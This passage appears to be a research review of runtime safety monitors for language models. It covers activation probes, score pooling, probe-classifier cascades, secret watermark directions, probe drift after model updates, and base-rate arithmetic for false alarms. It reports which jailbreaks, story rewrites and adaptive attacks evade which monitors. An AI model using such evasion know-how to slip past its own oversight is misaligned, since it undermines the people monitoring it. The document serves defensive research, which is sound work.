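Oldfield and colleagues mainly tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the original run. They gave the finished transcript back to the same model in a different chat format, or with an added system prompt, and trained new monitors on the resulting activations. Monitors that used the original activations had an AUROC at most 0.014 higher than the best of these alternatives, so most of the useful information was recoverable from the text. This weakens the idea that the original activations contain information the text does not. They are still cheaper to use, because the provider already has them and would have to pay for a second pass.

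### From token scores to one decision

A probe can score every token, and the monitor then has to pool the scores into one number. The choice of rule matters a lot, as three invented texts show. Ordinary tokens score −1 and alarming ones score 5:

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean over 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 1,000 tokens, one alarming word | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Harmful request, 20 tokens, 15 alarming in a row | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
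| The same 15 tokens within 1,000 tokens of code | −0.91 | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the request hidden in code, and the maximum flags the harmless text. Only the highest average over a short span classifies all three correctly.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. They aimed to detect conversations that were "high-stakes" rather than harmful, meaning that the model's answer could have serious consequences, as with medical advice. The plain mean did nearly as well as the two best rules, which are weighted averages over all tokens. One of these, the attention probe, learns a second set of weights for how much each token counts.

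The mean failed in Google DeepMind's tests, which included much longer texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long ordinary prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions to classify prompts:

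| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
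| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The fourth monitor, which the team chose for further tests, performed about as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Some of the ordinary prompts came from Google's user traffic, but the false-positive rates are from test sets, not live use. All these monitors classify prompts, so they detect harmful requests, not harmful compliance.

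Rules that favour the highest scores also have a weakness. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that a few technical terms were enough to cause a false alarm in harmless conversations about biology. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 36% more harmful cases than a strong earlier probe, so a detection rate of 50% would rise to 68%. However, neighbouring windows overlap, and a single token with a very high score appears in up to 16 of them, so the eight highest windows may all reflect the same word.

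### A probe backed by a stronger classifier

Anthropic's system comes closest to a runtime monitor for harmful compliance, because its classifiers evaluate the request and answer together while the model is writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe trained on activations from all layers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

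The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to decide at every token. Suppose two answers have the same harmless opening and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm in the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by

exp(zₜ)/Σ exp(z),

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t. The harmless opening has a low score, so it hardly counts in training, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. During use, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the monitor has to store only one number between tokens.

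The probe uses very little compute. By the paper's estimate, a probe covering every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless science requests, though. The two made fairly different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

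The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier only if the probe's score is high. It then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

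| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The last system had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and the first had 13 in 695,000. If both were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the last system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

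The refusal rate of about 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges. Some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, far below the 1% or 5% that most studies of activation statistics allow. The traffic figures don't measure how much harmful help the system missed.

Kramár and colleagues let prompts with very low probe scores through, flag those with very high scores, and send only the uncertain cases in between to the stronger model, Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

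McKenzie and colleagues show why a second stage is useful. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor caught 55% but needed up to a million times as much computation. When they sent only the 40% of cases closest to the median probe score to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, they matched the AUROC of running that model on every case.

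Routing by the median suits their data because half of the cases were high-stakes, so the median score was probably near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary cases. In traffic where high-stakes cases are rare, the median score would belong to an ordinary message, and a provider would need a different rule.

### Statistics computed from learned directions

HERALD, a detector from Mohammad and Bayazıt's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), falls between a fixed statistic and a probe. It uses labelled prompts to find a harm direction for each layer, which is the difference between the average harmful and average harmless hidden states, adjusted for how much prompts vary within each class. For a new prompt, it measures how closely the last token's hidden state aligns with the direction at each layer, on a scale from −1 to 1.

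It then summarises the sequence in seven numbers, including the final value, the mean, the total rise and the share of steps that go up. For example, one prompt's alignments over four layers might be 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and another's might be 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Both end at 0.4, but the first rises at all three steps and the second at only one. A very small neural network turns the seven numbers into a decision. The trend features resemble those that Nikolenko and colleagues computed from entropy, but they track a learned quantity across layers instead of a quantity with a fixed definition across tokens.

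On OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged an F1 score of 89.3 out of 100 across eight benchmarks, compared with 84.7 and 85.0 for two simpler detectors that use the same model's activations. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that the final layer's alignment is informative by itself, and that the shape of the sequence helps most with jailbreaks.

The best of four separate safety classifiers averaged 87.8. HERALD outperformed all four on the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak with OLMo2-7B (98.4 against 96.9), but not with any of the other three models. With OLMo2-7B, it scored 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation data, well below the best classifier's 81.5. HERALD judges only prompts, so it cannot detect whether the model complies.

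### Probes that learn surface patterns

A probe can be much less accurate on prompts from datasets it was not trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's hidden state to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless one. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. Larger models did not solve the problem. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on prompts from the datasets it was trained on but caught fewer than 1% of AdvBench requests.

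A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar data, usually with above 95% accuracy. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, such as by turning "bomb" into "bread". On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share fell to 4%. The study's probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding questions.

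The form of the training data probably explains much of the failure on new datasets. Both harmful sets in that test consist largely of questions, while the harmless set, Alpaca, consists mainly of instructions. AdvBench requests are also instructions, so a probe that had learned to detect questions would classify them as harmless. Dang and colleagues had the same problem with attention entropy when they compared harmful requests with maths problems.

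Better training data can reduce false alarms. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and their chosen probe flagged only 6.7% of new questions of this kind. But He and colleagues report that false alarms persisted in biology even though earlier training sets already contained many harmless scientific conversations. McKenzie and colleagues had also filtered out examples that depended on a few telltale words, yet their probe classified a question about a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an emergency exit.

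### Probes after a model update

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models, and tested the same probes on the updated versions. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe target, layer, update and training sample, and Duan defines a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

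Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, caused large drops in probe performance in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices, caused them in 43% of cases, and applying LoRA to a quantised model caused them in 54%. Across all updates, 36% of harmfulness probes had large drops, and the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-positive rate typically fell by ten percentage points.

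The updated activations usually still encoded the information, but along a different direction. New probes trained on these activations recovered about 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs both versions of the model on the same texts and fits a matrix that converts the new activations back into the old form, so the original probe works again. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the harmfulness probes returned to their original level on average.

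A fixed formula has no learned direction for a model update to make outdated, but updates can still invalidate its threshold, the choice of layer, and the choice of whether to treat high or low values as suspicious. Duan tested only probes, so it is unclear whether entropy monitors would degrade less than probes after updates.

### A direction the attacker does not know

An attacker with a copy of the model can train a similar probe and search for prompts that evade it. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by basing the monitor on a randomly chosen direction that they keep secret. They fine-tune the model so that its hidden states point towards this direction during harmful answers and away from it during harmless ones. The monitor measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the direction at each token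 of the answer and averages the results, giving later tokens more weight.

They compared this watermark with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Attack | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak templates | 33% | 46% |
| Nested stories | 86% | 67% |
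| Translations | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 75% | 68% |
| AutoDAN adapted to the monitor | 93% | 37% |

In the last row, the attacker practised on another probe or on a watermark with a different secret direction. This helped against the probe but not against the watermark, because practice at evading one random direction helps little with evading another. The 37% overstates the watermark's protection, because an attacker could instead use ordinary AutoDAN, which produced harmful answers that the watermark missed 68% of the time.

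The tests also excluded attackers who can query the deployed monitor. The watermark reduces the computational advantage of activation monitors, because the provider has to fine-tune the model itself. Fine-tuning lowered scores on most of seven general benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points.

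## How many alarms are true when harm is rare

If far fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, a monitor that flags only 1% of benign answers can still produce alarms that are almost all false. Computer security researchers encountered this problem with intrusion detection systems, which search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in.

### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network with one security officer. Its computers produce a million log entries a day, and two attempted intrusions leave traces in about ten entries each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

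Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true. Let π be the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. A share πt of all traffic is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is benign and flagged, so

share of alarms that are true = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If the detector catches every intrusion and flags 0.001% of benign entries, two thirds of its alarms are true. Catching only 70% of intrusions lowers this to 58%. But if the detector flags 0.1% of benign entries, only about 2% of its alarms are true, even if it catches every intrusion.

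The officer would then get about 100 false alarms a day (Axelsson counts ten log entries as one event), which is few enough to check. Axelsson still expected the officer to learn to ignore every alarm. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations and other plants. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

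He then looked at published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed, including all the systems designed to detect unusual behaviour. Some of those designed to detect known attack patterns came close to the allowed rate.

### How often chat traffic contains harm

No published figure seems to measure harmful compliance exactly. The closest figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which forecasts how often the model's answers will break OpenAI's content policies before any other safeguard acts. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically.

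Other sources count things other than harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many messages show signs of distress, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions for signs that the chatbot might undermine the user's own judgement. Public datasets include *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a million conversations collected by offering free, anonymous access to ChatGPT, and *ShareChat* (2025), which covers conversations from five chatbots.

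| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 forecast | Answers that break the sexual content policy | 0.07% of turns |
| Same | Answers that break the mental health policy | 0.02% of turns |
| Same | Answers that break the harassment policy | 0.0086% of turns |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT messages | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | about 0.076% of conversations |
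| Zhao and colleagues | Toxic requests, by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% of user turns |
| Same | Toxic answers, by the same tool | 5.18% of chatbot turns |
| *ShareChat* | Toxic answers, by two detectors | 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations |

The toxicity figures are much higher partly because toxicity is a broad category. One of the two detectors used on both public datasets flags rude or disrespectful comments, among other things. In WildChat, 89% of the requests that the moderation tool flagged were sexual. One detector flagged 6% of user turns and the other flagged 8%, but both flagged only 3.7%.

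Old models probably explain some of the difference too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models generate new responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of undesirable behaviour were on average within a factor of about three of those in OpenAI's own traffic, which suggests that WildChat's users are not so unusual.

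Jailbreaks are less common than toxicity, even in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 copies of seven popular jailbreak prompts, or about one per 270 turns. About half of these led to an answer that at least one detector flagged.

OpenAI's forecasts are also uncertain. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put harassment at 0.056% of turns, more than six times the later figure for GPT-5.6. But the later card found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so the gap must come largely from changes in measurement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that such forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The study excluded business traffic, API traffic and temporary chats, where harm may be more or less common.

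The three forecast rates in the table give a combined rate of about 0.1%, if few answers break two policies at once. So one in 1,000 is a reasonable base rate for a monitor that covers several kinds of harm, and one in 10,000 for a monitor that covers a single kind. Substantive help with weapons is presumably much rarer.

### From error rates to alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harm and flags 5% of benign exchanges. In a million exchanges, it would do the following:

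| | Harm in 1 of 1,000 | Harm in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Benign exchanges flagged | 49,950 | 49,995 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| False-positive rate at which half would be true | 0.095% | 0.0095% |

Catching more of the harm barely increases the share of alarms that are true. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching all of it would raise that share from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 3.7%.

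If the monitor stops answers automatically, it interrupts about 53 harmless users for every harmful answer it stops. If people review the alarms instead, the volume becomes a problem. *Who's in Charge?* uses 100 million conversations a day as an example of a chatbot's scale, and a 5% false-alarm rate would then produce about five million false alarms a day. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, reviewers would still face 190,000 alarms a day at a false-alarm rate low enough for half the alarms to be true.

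The same formula can be applied to monitors from earlier sections, with their published error rates:

| Monitor | Caught | Benign flagged | True alarms, 1 in 1,000 | True alarms, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTRY on Llama 3 8B | 100% | 19% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| TERM's score, direction learned | 77% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| MTK against GCG, strict threshold | 19% | 0.1% | 16% | 1.9% |
| Google's attention probe, highest 10-token average | 91% | 0.7% | 12% | 1.3% |

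These results are probably optimistic because all except SENTRY's count harmful or jailbreak prompts rather than harmful compliance. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reworded 647 harmful requests to vary how plainly each stated the harm. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of them when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. At a 1% false-positive rate, each monitor's detection rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for those it answered.

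The model answered 344 requests only when they were softly worded, and the monitors caught between 7% and 56% of these. If such requests made up 1 in 10,000 exchanges, between 0.07% and 0.6% of alarms would be true. The study attributes the problem to both the model and the monitors relying on explicit wording as a sign of harm.

### From AUROC to alarms

Many studies of activation statistics report only AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate. Converting it into error rates requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If harmful and benign scores are both normal with the same standard deviation, the gap between them is d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and the share of harm caught at a false-positive rate f is

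t = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an AUROC of 0.941, d is 2.21. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the benign average, which is 0.88 above the harmful average, so the monitor catches 19% of harm.

The last column of the next table covers a different use, in which a statistic that takes little compute decides which exchanges go to a stronger classifier. It assumes a threshold low enough to send 95% of harmful exchanges to that classifier.

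| Statistic | AUROC | Harm caught at 0.1% false positives | True alarms, 1 in 1,000 | Benign traffic passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predictive entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.669 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 85% |
| Compliance words against refusal words | 0.771 | 2% | 2% | 72% |
| Entropy monotonicity, Llama and Qwen | 0.941 | 19% | 16% | 29% |
| A monitor with 95% detection and 5% false positives | 0.990 | 58% | 37% | 5% |

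The monitor in the last row, which looked so poor in rare-harm traffic, is better than any of the three published statistics above it.

Mean entropy would be almost useless as a first stage. The stronger classifier would still have to examine 85% of benign traffic, and harm would make up 0.11% of what it received, compared with 0.10% of all traffic. With monotonicity as the first stage, it would examine 29% of benign traffic, and the share of harm would rise to 0.33%. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic forwarded only about 5.5% of it. In both entropy examples, the first stage also misses 5% of harm, which the second stage cannot recover.

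The figures for monotonicity apply only to benign prompts like those in its main test. Against harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, its AUROC was about 0.35, and a first stage set to keep 95% of harmful cases would also send about 99% of these harmless prompts to the next stage.

The normal assumption matters a great deal at such low false-positive rates because the result depends on the tails of the distributions. With the AUROC still at 0.941, the monitor catches 58% of harm at a 0.1% false-positive rate if the harmful scores have twice the standard deviation of the benign ones, but 0.4% if they have half.

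The formula can be far off. From MTK's AUROC of 0.942 on Llama 2 7B, it gives a detection rate of 73% at 5.4% false positives and 79% at 7.6%, but the actual rates were 11% and 100%. The converted figures are therefore rough guides, and a provider should measure detection directly at the threshold it plans to use.

### Repeated checks and small test sets

A runtime monitor may check every token, which gives it many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-token answer is

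1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%.

If a monitor checks every token with a 0.1% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 5,000-token answer is 99%. To keep the rate at 0.1% per 500-token answer, each check could have a false-positive rate of only 0.0002%. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real increase would be smaller, but it can still be large. Google's linear probe, scored by its highest running average, flagged long ordinary prompts almost 14 times as often as short ones. A provider can control the false-positive rate per answer by setting the threshold on the highest score in each complete benign answer, with separate thresholds for short and long answers if necessary.

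Very low false-positive rates are also hard to confirm. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign samples is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A provider therefore needs about that many benign samples with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.01%. If there is one false alarm, it needs about 47,000. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to rare misbehaviour, noting that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs about 0.003% of the time.

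Most of the test sets in this field are far too small to measure the low false alarm rates that matter when harm is rare. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 550 harmless questions in TERM's signal test, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of Anthropic's earlier safeguards, used 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. If those 19 extra refusals were independent, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.59 points.

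Using real traffic as the benign sample creates another problem, because some of it is harmful. With harm in 1 of 1,000 exchanges, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 harmful ones. A perfect monitor would flag all 30 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, unless someone read the flagged exchanges and corrected the labels.

### Why balanced test sets hide the problem

Researchers usually test monitors on similar numbers of harmful and benign examples because harmful ones are hard to collect. If harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 exchanges, someone would have to read about a million to find 100 harmful ones. Researchers can still measure the true-positive and false-positive rates on a balanced set, but the share of alarms that are true does not carry over to real traffic. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign examples, a monitor that detects 95% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the benign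 ones is right in 95% of its alarms.

F1 scores have the same problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict, from an AI agent's early steps, that it will do something unethical. Its 1,000 action sequences come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical. The smallest general model, Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the score a monitor gets by flagging everything in a balanced set. Three models trained as safety classifiers averaged only 0.18 to 0.26. Flagging everything would give an F1 score of 0.002 if 1 in 1,000 cases were harmful. Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate at that rate.

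Test sets built from difficult cases also make harm look more common than it is. In GPT-5.5's system card, the model broke the harassment policy on about 18% of OpenAI's challenging test prompts, roughly 300 times the estimated rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use.

The false-positive rate depends on the choice of benign examples. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a probe that flagged harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak when its threshold was set using only harmless prompts with alarming words, but not when it was set using a mixture of benign prompts. Axelsson suspected a similar flaw in the largest test of intrusion detectors of his time. The organisers had added new attacks to the final test but had not varied the background traffic, so the test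 included no unfamiliar but harmless activity.

### Uses that tolerate false alarms

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still help reviewers choose which exchanges to read. If 1 in 1,000 exchanges is harmful and reviewers read 1,000 at random, they find one harmful exchange on average. If they instead read 1,000 alarms from the monitor with 95% detection and 5% false positives, they find about 19. With entropy monotonicity at 0.1% false positives, they would find about 160 under the normal assumption, though the monitor would miss most harmful exchanges. A false alarm here takes some reading time but doesn't block a user's answer.

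OpenAI uses a monitor in a similar way for its internal coding agents. It rates the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. In a test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI found a rate of 0.01% for level 3 and no cases at level 4. The monitor rated known level-3 transcripts at 3 or above in 97.6% of checks, but there were only 21 such transcripts. When OpenAI removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, fewer than half of those cases were still rated 3 or above, although 95% were rated 2 or above. The monitor could therefore flag new kinds of misbehaviour but rate them too low to reach the review queue.

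Averages over many exchanges can also be informative when single alarms are not. If harm doubled from 1 in 1,000 exchanges one day to 2 in 1,000 the next, the monitor with 95% detection and 5% false positives would flag 5.18% of exchanges instead of 5.09%. With a million exchanges each day, that difference is 2.9 standard errors, so the provider would probably notice the change. Williams and colleagues had language models grade answers and compared the rates of disallowed content between releases. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and they forecast the direction correctly in 12.

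This works only if the false-positive rate stays the same. A rise from 5.0% to 5.1% would look almost exactly like the doubling of harm. Attention entropy and predictive entropy also respond to difficulty, so a week of school exams could raise the alarm rate without any increase in harm. To tell whether harm or false positives had increased, the provider could have people label a random sample of alarms from each period. But at these rates, a doubling of harm would raise the share of true alarms only from 1.9% to 3.7%, so reviewers would need to read roughly 800 alarms from each period to have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference.
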